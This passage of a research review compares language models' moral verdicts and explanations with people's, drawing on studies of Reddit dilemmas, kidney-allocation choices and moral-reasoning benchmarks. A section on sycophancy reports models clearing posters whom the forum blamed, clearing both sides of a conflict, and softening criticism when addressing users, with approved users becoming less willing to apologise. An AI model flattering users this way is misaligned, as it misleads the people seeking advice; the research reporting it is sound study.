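A model could therefore score 0.25 by being far too one-sided or by having no preference. The models seem to have been too one-sided, because their judgments were close to people's when people agreed and grew further apart as people became more divided. The gap reached about 0.34 for GPT models when people split almost evenly.

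GPT models were still less one-sided than a respondent who always gives the same verdict. If people split exactly evenly, a gap of 0.34 means the model splits 84 to 16. But the GPT models' average gap across all dilemmas was no smaller than the 0.25 that results from always siding with the majority. They must therefore have done worse than that strategy on the clearer dilemmas, probably by sometimes favoring the less popular verdict.

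The results at temperature 0, where a model's verdicts hardly vary, support the same conclusion. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.34, while always siding with the majority would have scored 0.25. The difference implies that the model sided with the minority on about 18% of dilemmas if those dilemmas were spread evenly across the levels of agreement, and on more if they were mostly close cases.

### Did the models lean towards "acceptable"?

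Russo and colleagues wrote in their preprint that when the best models settled on one verdict in the closest cases, it was usually "acceptable". They omitted this from the version published in March 2026, so it is weaker evidence than the gap itself. The preprint also reports that 63% of human comments cleared the poster and 27% blamed them, but the published paper swaps these figures. The preprint's figures fit other data from the forum better.

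If the lean is real, some of it may come from the wording of the question. Commenters judged whether someone was an "asshole", while the models were asked whether the person's behavior was morally unacceptable. Someone could easily think the boy was being a pain without thinking he had done anything immoral.

The retelling may also have changed the models' verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave 2,939 posts from early 2025 to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. Retelling a post in the third person changed 27.3% of the verdicts. Small irrelevant edits, such as different weather, changed 7.5%, about as many as asking again. The people in Russo and colleagues' data had judged the original posts rather than the retellings, so the difference in text could explain part of the gap. The comprehension check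 showed that the retellings preserved the main facts, but it did not test whether people would have judged them the same way as the originals.

The filtering also adds some uncertainty, because it kept only the posts whose retellings looked least like the forum, and these may not represent the rest. GPT-4o-mini did the rewriting and filtering and was also one of the models tested. This might have given it an advantage, although o1 and o3-mini did slightly better.

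### Choosing from all five verdicts

Sachdeva and van Nuenen used the original posts and let the models choose any of the forum's five verdicts. They tested seven models on 10,826 posts from October 2022 to March 2023. They chose this period to avoid posts in the models' training data. Each model judged every post three times, except GPT-4, which judged them twice because of the cost.

The last column of the table shows how consistent each model's repeated verdicts were, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 if the verdicts always match and 0 if they match no more often than they would by chance.

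| Who answered | Only the other party at fault | Only the poster at fault | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's official verdict | 76% | 17% | – |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88% | 7% | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku | 87% | 8% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 13% | 0.85 |
| Gemma 7B | 61% | 15% | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 31% | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 6% | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 79% | 0.37 |

The models leaned in different directions. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 were more lenient towards posters than the forum was, while Llama 2 blamed nearly everyone. Mistral mostly answered that both parties or neither were at fault, apparently because it interpreted the word "asshole" literally and assessed whether anyone deserved it. Models usually avoid such middle answers, but Mistral's preference for them had little to do with how difficult the dilemmas were.

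GPT-4's overall proportions of verdicts were close to the forum's, but it often disagreed about individual posts. It scored 0.34 on the same measure of agreement with the official verdicts, the highest of the seven models. The measure is strict when one verdict is very common, so a respondent who cleared every poster would match the forum 76% of the time but score no better than zero.

Most models were much more consistent with themselves than with one another. In one post, someone had refused to go into a store to buy emergency contraception for an 18-year-old sister with social anxiety and told her to do it herself. The top commenter blamed the poster for teaching a lesson at such a risky moment. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also blamed the poster, Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 cleared the poster, GPT-4 and Mistral blamed neither sibling, and Gemma blamed both. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose this post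 partly because the models disagreed so much about it.

For GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude Haiku, the more often a model repeated a verdict on a dilemma, the more commenters tended to agree with it, so its consistency gave some indication of how divided people were. This was not true of Llama 2 or Gemma.

The models from 2024 and 2025 in the later study also gave very consistent verdicts when they judged the same post repeatedly. At a temperature of 0.4, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of posts, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 86.6%. But pairs of the four models agreed on only 70.8% of posts on average. Verdicts that didn't single out one party were the least stable. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed a post's wording or point of view, or added a line meant to sway the verdict, about half of the "no one at fault" and "everyone at fault" verdicts changed, compared with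 9% of the verdicts that only the other party was at fault.

### Siding with the person who asks

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts in which forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models' answers cleared the poster of blame in 51% of cases.

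The corresponding human figure is 0% only because the researchers selected posts with that official verdict. Some commenters on those posts may well have taken the poster's side. Since every poster in the sample was blamed, it also can't show how often chatbots wrongly blame a poster.

An earlier study, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), included both 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed and 2,000 whose writers it had cleared. The models were told to answer only with the forum's terms for "at fault" or "not at fault".

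| Model | Cleared posters the forum blamed | Blamed posters the forum cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 21% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 14% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34% | 38% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 47% |

GPT-4o strongly favored posters, but Gemini judged them more harshly than the forum did. GPT-4o's leniency doesn't prove that it is sycophantic, because it could have different standards from the forum's and apply them no matter who is asking.

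Excessive approval also differs from extremity. Suppose Ana and Ben are roommates who have argued, and 60% of people side with Ana. An extreme model might side with Ana 98 times in 100, no matter who posted the story. A sycophantic model might side 98 times in 100 with whichever roommate posted it. If only Ana posts, the two models look the same.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge a conflict consistently when given each side's account. The study took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not at fault and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's point of view. A model that judges the conflict consistently should clear one narrator and blame the other. On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B.

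Claude's low rate suggests that many of its disagreements with the forum in the earlier study came from seeing the conflict differently rather than from siding with whoever was asking. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different posts.

The 48% figure is probably too high as an estimate of sycophancy. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the flipped posts had lost important details. If a retelling leaves out the worst thing the narrator did, a model can reasonably clear both sides. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points.

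Clearing both narrators may also have little to do with pleasing the user. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the posts in the third person, so the user no longer seemed to be one of the parties, GPT-4o's rate of clearing both sides fell only from 40% to 35%, and Llama 3.3 70B's stayed almost the same (67% and 68%). The models may have trusted whichever account they were given, or been reluctant to blame anyone.

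However, models become less critical when they address the user directly. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) covers seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reports that models which judged a poster to be wrong in a separate evaluation often didn't tell the poster so. Models much more rarely told a poster they were wrong when the separate evaluation had gone in the poster's favor.

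Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models blamed the narrator alone less often when they weren't asked for a verdict. In a sample chosen to balance the different verdicts, the models did so in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a verdict first. When they received only the story, with no instructions, this fell to 9.2%, and 21% of the replies contained no clear verdict. Another model sorted these replies by verdict, which is difficult. Two people who tried it agreed only 66% of the time on the exact verdict, though they agreed 89% of the time on whether the narrator was to blame.

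The finding that models rarely express indecision may therefore apply mainly when someone asks them for a decision, as Huang did. A chatbot that gives the same verdict 96% of the time when it has to choose may give a sympathetic, noncommittal reply to someone who just describes the problem.

Models do not always side with a confident narrator. In one post, a man whose girlfriend got severe anxiety from caffeine asked whether he was wrong to question her choice of caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed neither of them. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

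Approval can still affect the people who receive it. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either an approving chatbot or a less approving one. Those with the approving chatbot thought they were more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's answers as better.

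### The values behind the verdicts

Russo and colleagues also compared the commenters' reasons with the models' by counting the values mentioned in each. They used a language model to pick out phrases such as "emotional well-being of your brother" and found 3,783 different expressions. Software and five human reviewers then sorted these into 60 values. The table shows how often the models' five most common values came up, as a share of all values mentioned.

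| Value | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Each group's ten most common values | 81.6% | 35.2% |

If all 60 values had been equally common, any ten would have made up 16.7% of the mentions. Nine of the top ten values were the same for models and people, but the models relied on them far more heavily. People more often brought up other considerations, such as inclusivity and convenience.

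The difference was smaller within individual dilemmas. Russo and colleagues measured the variety of values in each one with normalized entropy, which is 0 if the same value appears in every reason and 1 if all the values are equally common. The average was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models. The difference was larger where people disagreed about the verdict.

Some of this difference is to be expected, because each writer has favorite themes and a few models wrote thousands of the reasons, while thousands of people wrote the others. The counting method may also exaggerate it. Chatbots tend to name values outright, while a commenter may just ask the poster "What were you thinking?", which is much harder to assign to one of 60 categories.

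## Comparisons of the reasons given and of attention to detail

A model that gives the same verdict almost every time may still explain it carefully. Some researchers have tested this by asking people to judge models' explanations, and others by examining what the explanations contain. People often prefer a chatbot's explanation to another person's. Studies of content have produced less consistent results, partly because it is hard to say what a good moral explanation should include.

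### What readers think of the explanations

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, with those by university students. The 286 US adults who passed the survey's checks, out of 299 who completed it, read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral offenses, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five broke social conventions, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. The readers did not know that a computer had written half of the passages, and only seven guessed.

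For each pair, readers said which passage was better on ten qualities, or that they had no preference. GPT-4 did better than the students on seven of the ten, including trustworthiness, fairness and virtue. The preferences were fairly modest. When asked which passage they agreed with more, readers chose GPT-4's in about two more pairs than the student's, on average. That would be six pairs to four if they always had a preference. The difference was about three pairs for intelligence and zero for compassion.

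Aharoni and colleagues picked the best student answers from a group of 68 people but used GPT-4's first answer every time, so the selection favored the students. But students writing a few sentences for a survey have little reason to polish them. Most of the moral offenses were also plainly wrong, so the ratings are weak evidence of how well GPT-4 handled hard cases.

Dillion and colleagues, who had earlier found the 0.95 correlation between model and human ratings, compared GPT-4o with an expert in a 2025 study. They set its advice on 50 dilemmas against that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". The 900 raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, according to Scientific American. In a first study, 501 US adults had also preferred explanations from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo to those of other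 participants, though the differences were small, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*.

In 2023, three researchers at the Wharton business school ran a similar comparison with Appiah's column. According to Knowledge at Wharton, ordinary participants preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time, while professionals, including ethics professors and clergy, saw no clear difference in usefulness. Both comparisons involve only one expert, who was writing for newspaper readers. They show that people like the chatbots' advice at least as much as a respected columnist's, but they don't show that the advice is better reasoned.

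### When people suspect a machine

After Aharoni and colleagues told readers that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, the readers correctly identified that passage about 71% of the time on average. Their accuracy ranged from 58% to 82% depending on the act.

Garcia and colleagues found much the same with older models. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Each answer was a yes or no with a short justification. In 2024, new participants read a mixture of these answers, guessed who had written each one, and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess. They were right 64% of the time when the model was text-davinci-002 and 71% when it was the better model, text-davinci-003. It often repeated the wording of the question, for example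 by beginning with "it is not appropriate to".

Participants agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, regardless of who had written them. Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. But nobody told the participants who the author was, so they could instead have attributed answers to a machine because they disagreed with them. Randomly labeling the answers as human or AI would separate these explanations.

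Despite this, participants agreed more with text-davinci-003 than with people in dilemmas that require direct personal harm, such as the footbridge case. Garcia and colleagues suggest that the model's answers may have seemed better reasoned. The model's verdicts could also explain the result, because the agreement score averaged ratings of the verdict and the justification, and the model rejected personal harm more consistently than people did.

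Readers can agree with a model more often than with people simply because it always gives the majority's verdict. In an invented example, 80% of readers and 70% of the people who wrote answers oppose pushing the man off the footbridge, and the model always opposes it. Even if all the explanations were equally good, readers would agree with the model's verdict 80% of the time and with a randomly chosen person's 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2).

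### How much of the preference is style

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the higher ratings to the style of the passages. Some details of the original study support this. GPT-4's passages were on average about 25% longer than the students', even after the researchers had told it to keep them short. When readers explained how they told the passages apart, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that such differences might matter, but point out that style and content are hard to separate, since people use word choice to work out what a writer means.

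Garcia and colleagues tried to remove the differences in style. They gave text-davinci-003 real human answers as examples and had it rewrite the answers from text-davinci-002 in simple language, in under 120 characters and with occasional spelling mistakes. Participants then identified the author correctly less than 60% of the time, and in the personal dilemmas they no longer preferred the machine's answers.

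This is weaker evidence for style than it appears, because participants' preference for text-davinci-002 in personal dilemmas was too small to distinguish from chance even before the rewriting. They clearly preferred text-davinci-003, but the researchers never rewrote its answers. Cutting an explanation to 120 characters also removes some of its reasons. In the original answers, length, typos and use of the first person affected participants' guesses about the author but did not predict agreement.

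Style probably accounts for some of the high ratings, though nobody has measured how much. A better test would have a model rewrite the human answers in its own style without adding any reasons, so readers could compare the reasons alone.

### The same kind of reason for every dilemma

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scored the reasons 13 models gave in their answers, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which sorts reasons into six stages. At stages 1 and 2, people reason from punishment and self-interest. At stages 3 and 4, they reason from other people's expectations and from rules and social order. At stages 5 and 6, they appeal to abstract principles, such as rights or universal ethics.

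In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, Heinz could save his dying wife by stealing a drug he can't afford. Saying he shouldn't steal it because he would go to prison is stage 1 reasoning, while saying he shouldn't because society depends on people obeying the law is stage 4. Saying that a right to life outweighs a right to property would usually count as stage 5. The stage depends on the reason, so people at the same stage can reach opposite verdicts.

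The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, answered the Heinz dilemma and five others: the trolley problem, an overloaded lifeboat, a doctor deciding whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise. Kasat and colleagues posed each dilemma in three ways: on its own, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Another language model assigned a stage to each of the more than 600 answers.

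| Stage | Models' answers | Typical for people, according to Kasat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

The average stage hardly changed between dilemmas, ranging from 5.28 for the stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley. Kasat and colleagues conclude that models may have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without reasoning that way, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

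The models seem to use the language of high principle for almost every dilemma, but the scores are a poor measure of nuance. Two answers at stage 5 can have little in common. One might weigh a starving family's needs against a shopkeeper's property, and the other a patient's right to know against the distress the truth would cause. If nearly every answer is in the top two stages, the average scores for different dilemmas will also be close, however much the reasons differ.

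Kasat and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation (a measure of how consistent scores are) above 0.90, and they take it as a sign that the models ignore the differences between dilemmas. But the version they used excludes differences in average score between dilemmas, so a high value mainly shows that the models that scored highest on one dilemma also scored highest on the others.

The comparison with people is weaker still, because no people answered these dilemmas. The paper takes its human baseline partly from the original Moral Machine study, which recorded people's choices but not their reasons. The models' results aren't fully consistent either, since the percentages in the table imply an average stage of about 5.1, which is lower than the average reported for any of the six dilemmas.

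Some objections apply to any scoring by stages. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists dispute Kohlberg's theory. They add that the highest stages closely resemble the answers that post-training rewards, so a high score may only show that the training worked as intended. The language models that did the scoring had similar training and may favor the same vocabulary. Three models gave similar average scores as judges, but they could share a bias, and no human raters checked their scores.

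Some models, including Llama 4 Scout and GPT-OSS-120B, gave reasons at stages 5 and 6 but chose actions that the researchers considered more typical of stages 3 and 4. A mismatch between reasons and choices would be a serious fault in an adviser, but it is hard to establish with this theory because people can defend either stealing the drug or not stealing it with reasons from any stage.

### How added details change the verdict

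Another way to test attention to detail is to change a dilemma and see whether the verdict changes. Sauter and Schirmer did this with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill the gang's leader.

GPT-4o rewrote the dilemmas, and the researchers checked the results. Each new version kept the same available actions but added one of three kinds of detail. Some stated the benefit of breaking the rule, such as preventing a greater loss of life. Some described the victims' suffering vividly, for instance by mentioning their screams. Others replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages became "your family".

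Across the 22 models, nearly all the details made breaking the rule more likely, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Most models responded most strongly to the stated benefits, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and close relationships.

The researchers also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person only one version of each dilemma. People's choices shifted by 12 points on average for a close relationship, 10 or 11 for vivid suffering and 8 for stated benefits. These shifts were about as large as the models', but stated benefits had the smallest effect on people and the largest on most models.

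That difference in order is uncertain because the human sample was small. If everyone answered all 20 dilemmas, about 33 people saw each version. With groups this small, chance alone would typically change the measured effect on a single dilemma by about 12 points. Even averaged over the 20 dilemmas, a gap of 4 points between two kinds of detail could easily be due to chance. The small sample also affects the comparison of individual dilemmas, where the models' shifts correlated only weakly or moderately with people's (0.28 to 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.09 to 0.40 for Claude Sonnet 4.5). Noise in the human answers would lower these correlations even if the models responded exactly as people do.

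The study also doesn't show that the models weighed the details sensibly. All the details gave a reason to break the rule, and Sauter and Schirmer did not add irrelevant ones for comparison. A model swayed by any extra sentence in favor of an option could produce the same results.

A more reliable finding is that models that strongly favored the rule shifted about as much, on average, as models closer to undecided. A model can therefore respond to details about as much as people do and still give one-sided verdicts. For example, a close relationship might raise the share of answers that break the rule by 10 points, from 5% to 15%, but the other 85% would still follow it.

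### Noticing what matters

Most of these dilemmas make it obvious what is morally important. But someone who asks for advice may mention it in passing, among details that don't matter. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can pick out the important features when nothing draws attention to them.

The researchers ran two experiments with GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The first used 12 cases from published research, most of which make their moral features plain. For the second, the researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language from unpublished stories, and an expert in moral philosophy chose the best 12. In both experiments, the models and 22 members of the public listed the morally relevant features of each case, divided 100 points among them by importance, explained why they mattered, reached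 a conclusion and identified what further information would be useful.

Nearly 600 people in each experiment then judged the answers in pairs, without knowing who had written them. Kilov and colleagues turned these judgments into a score for each respondent, with the public's score set at 0. If a model's score is β, the probability that a judge prefers its answer to the public's is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵝ). GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features in the published cases, a probability of 58%. The table gives the probabilities for that task wherever the difference from the public was statistically significant.

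| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |

On the published cases, no model did significantly worse than the public at any of the five tasks. On the new cases, Claude and Gemini were worse than the public at judging how important each feature of the story was. But no model was clearly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at identifying missing information.

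The human answers had an advantage in both experiments. For each published case, the researchers collected four to six human answers and chose the best, and they made a similar selection for the new cases. Each model gave only one answer per case, so an average member of the public might not have beaten Claude even on the new cases. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may also have influenced the judges. But the selection and most of the style differences were present in both experiments, so neither easily explains why the results changed.

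Professional philosophers also answered the new cases, and the judges rated their answers no better than the public's on any task. The cases were mostly about personal relationships, so perhaps answering them well takes no special training. The judges may also have been unable to recognize expert reasoning, or may not have valued it. If so, their ratings are also a limited guide to how well the models reason.

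### Are the tests too pessimistic?

Seth Lazar, a co-author of that study, later argued that several negative findings about models' moral reasoning are overstated. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a 2025 collection of 1,000 dilemmas. Philosophers wrote a list of points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and a language model checks how many of these points another model's answer includes. The best models scored only about 60% to 75%.

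Zhu and Lazar think the comparison was unfair because the philosophers listed everything that might matter, while the models wrote ordinary answers. A good answer may leave out many relevant points so that it can develop a few. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write their own lists for 100 of the dilemmas. The table shows how much of the philosophers' lists each model covered, weighted by the importance of each point.

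| Model | In its own list | In an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 54% |

The results suggest that the models know most of the relevant considerations and mention more of them when asked for a list. But the small Llama and Mistral models covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the test may be too easy to distinguish good reasoning from a long list of standard concerns. A useful baseline would be how much of one philosopher's list another philosopher covers.

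In a sample of 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 points that appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'. About four-fifths of that difference came from points about practical wisdom, framing and uncertainty, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or separating facts from assumptions. The models and the philosophers were almost equal on points about consequences. The models were therefore especially thorough about how to present a careful answer, but it is less clear that they were better at seeing what was at stake in a particular case.

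Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' points were too specific. Some combined two requirements, and others required an answer to make its point in a particular way, although MoReBench's instructions call for points that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote the 44% of the points that seemed to break this rule. The same answers from 13 models then scored an average of 89.3%, up from 70.9%.

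This shows that the original scores depended heavily on wording, but not that the higher scores are more accurate. Making a requirement more general also makes it easier to meet, and some of the specific requirements may have tested the attention to detail in question. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89% on the new version, only one point below Claude Opus 4.6. No people wrote answers for comparison, so neither set of scores shows whether models reason better or worse than people.

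The two studies are compatible. MoReBench's dilemmas are carefully written, and Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well on them but fail in messier situations where it has to work out what matters. They also tested more recent models than Kilov and colleagues did. Finding out whether the weakness remains would require testing the newer models on cases with hidden moral features.

### Balanced reasons and fixed verdicts

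A chatbot's explanation doesn't seem less nuanced than an ordinary person's. Readers often prefer the chatbot's, and newer models can list most of the considerations a philosopher would. But chatbots' explanations vary less than people's. Russo and colleagues found that models' reasons drew on a narrower range of values than forum users' did, and the models Kasat and colleagues tested nearly always appealed to high principle.

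A thorough explanation doesn't make a verdict more likely to vary. Suppose a model lists the same reasons on each side every time someone describes the same dilemma, and always rates one side slightly stronger. Each answer will look balanced, but the verdict will always be the same. A group of people, by contrast, could each give a single blunt reason and still split evenly on the verdict.

Even a moderate verdict can misrepresent a divided public if a chatbot gives it every time. Barabadi and colleagues used a version of the trolley problem with three options. Of the students who had answered it, 27% would push the man, 34% would flip the switch and 39% would do nothing. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both chose the switch, the middle option, but about two-thirds of the students chose something else.

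## Why one model's answers bunch together where a crowd's spread out

Even if nothing is wrong with the model, the percentage of its answers that favor an option could differ greatly from the percentage of people who choose it, because the human figure mostly reflects disagreement between people, while the model's reflects variation in one system's answers.

Suppose 70% of people choose option A and a model chooses A every time. The model always sides with the majority, but its share of A answers is 1.00 and the human share is 0.70, a gap of 0.30. A person who always gave the same answer would have a gap of 0.30 if that answer was A and 0.70 if it was B. If everyone in the crowd were this consistent, their average gap would be 0.42 (0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70), which is larger than the model's.

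The same calculation can be applied to the forum verdicts that Russo and colleagues collected. A randomly chosen commenter who always gave the same verdict on a given dilemma would have an average gap of about 0.33 from the crowd. At a temperature of 1, the ten models had average gaps between 0.23 and 0.34, so nearly all of them were at least as close to the crowd as a typical individual commenter.

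### Asking one person many times

Real people do waver, and *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* comes fairly close to asking one person the same question sixty times. In its main analysis, 52 people saw the same six pairs of kidney patients twice per session, for up to ten sessions. The researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the features to make people less likely to recognize a pair.

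| Pair of patients | How the crowd split | How often people gave their own usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard pair 1 | 53 to 47 | 86% |
| Hard pair 2 | 63 to 37 | 86% |
| Hard pair 3 | 72 to 28 | 88% |
| Three easy pairs | over 99 to 1 | 99% or more |

Someone who answered at random would score about 60% on the last measure, because random answers rarely split exactly evenly. On the first hard pair, the answers of sixty different people would split about 32 to 28, while those of one typical person asked sixty times would split about 52 to 8.

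By a rough estimate from the published averages and standard deviations, two answers from the same person on a hard pair would differ about 20% of the time, while answers from two different people would differ 40% to 50% of the time. So most of the crowd's spread comes from lasting disagreement between people, but a fair amount comes from people changing their own answers.

Larger studies give similar figures. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answer to the same kidney dilemma 6% to 20% of the time on average. They did so more often when some features favored one patient and some favored the other. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) had 288 people rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then rate them again about a week later.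 Although 49% of the ratings changed, only 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other (10% in the footbridge case).

People may change their answers for reasons that don't apply to a model answering in a new conversation. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney patients, and four changed their opinions during the discussion. In the ten-session study, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, which suggests hesitation more than carelessness. A model's answers to the same prompt vary because the software picks words partly by chance. Even if they varied as much as a person's, the variation might not reflect the same kind of doubt.

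The models' answers don't bunch together much more than a single person's, though. On an evenly divided question, someone who gave their usual answer 86% of the time would have a gap of 0.36 from the crowd. The GPT models had a gap of about 0.34 on the closest forum dilemmas. The models in the kidney study were somewhat more consistent than people. On the five pairs that involved a trade-off between features, the rate at which they went against their usual choice ranged from 0% (Gemma 3 27B) to 11% (DeepSeek-R1). People did so 12% to 14% of the time on the hard pairs above. Both comparisons are rough because the people and the models faced different dilemmas.

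Dickerson and colleagues address the objection that comparing one model with many people is unfair. They say that they are not treating the model as a population, and that the comparison suits a setting where an institution consults a single system repeatedly. This seems right as a point about consequences, because a model can be no more rigid than an ordinary person and still narrow the range of advice that people receive. If 1,000 people each took the 70-to-30 question to a different friend, about 300 would hear that B was the better choice, but none would if they all asked the same chatbot. They wouldn't notice that they had all received the same answer, since, as Russo and colleagues point out, a user usually gets a single reply.

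### What temperature adds

At a temperature of 0.5, a 60/40 split becomes about 69/31, since 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) is 0.69, and at 0 it becomes 100/0. Temperatures above 1 make the split more even, but a strong leaning remains visible unless the temperature is very high. At a temperature of 2, a 60/40 split becomes 55/45, and a 90/10 split 75/25.

In the forum study, the ten models' average gap was 0.35 at a temperature of 0 and 0.29 at a temperature of 1. Testing only at 0 would therefore overstate the gap, but most of it remains at 1.

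Temperature mattered even less in the kidney study. When Dickerson and colleagues raised it to 2, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 27B still gave the same answer all ten times on each of the 14 pairs. If the models had chosen one answer only 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, about a quarter of their answers at 2 should have gone the other way.

One result seems to contradict this. On the sixth and ninth pairs, most models preferred one patient at a temperature of 1 and the other patient at 0 and 2. Temperature is an unlikely cause, since changing it doesn't alter which of two short answers is more probable. Swapping the results for those two pairs removes the contradiction for seven of the eight original models, so the pairs most likely changed places between the runs.

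People divide over hard cases and agree about easy ones, but a high temperature can spread a model's answers on both. In the experiment with eight patient profiles, Gemini 1.5 Pro at a temperature of 1 chose the healthy young light drinker in every comparison and the old heavy drinker with a history of cancer in 1% of comparisons. At a temperature of 2, its choices were split almost evenly on nearly everything, and it chose the first patient 50% of the time and the second 46%.

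### Varied personas and pooled models

If the gap existed only because one system was being compared with many people, making the model side more like a crowd should remove it. Russo and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

The researchers first gave the model a different persona for each answer. One version of the prompt described a Reddit user whose age and gender followed the mix that the forum's users had reported. The other included scores for age, gender and political leaning that they had inferred from where each commenter posted. The average gaps were 0.29 and 0.27. Plain prompting did slightly better, at 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.23 for o1.

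This is a fairly weak test, because people of the same age, gender and politics still disagree about roommates and relatives. Dickerson and colleagues ran a more direct test using the kidney choices of 132 people. They showed a model 20 of one person's choices and had it predict that person's next 20. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61% without the examples to 57% with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, from 58% to 64%. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices reached 82%, so the examples contained a pattern that the language models mostly failed to use.

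The other approach was to pool different models. For each dilemma, Russo and colleagues collected verdicts from a panel of all ten models, which came from six families. The panel's average gap was 0.22, barely better than o1's 0.23. On the dilemmas that divided people most, its gap was about 0.30, compared with 0.34 for the GPT models.

An estimate of what ten people would have achieved shows how disappointing this is. The table assumes that each person sticks to one verdict per dilemma, and uses the models' results at a temperature of 0, where each model nearly always repeats its verdict.

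| Who answered | One respondent | Ten respondents pooled |
|---|---|---|
| People (estimate) | 0.33 | about 0.10 |
| Models at temperature 0 | 0.35 on average | 0.29 |

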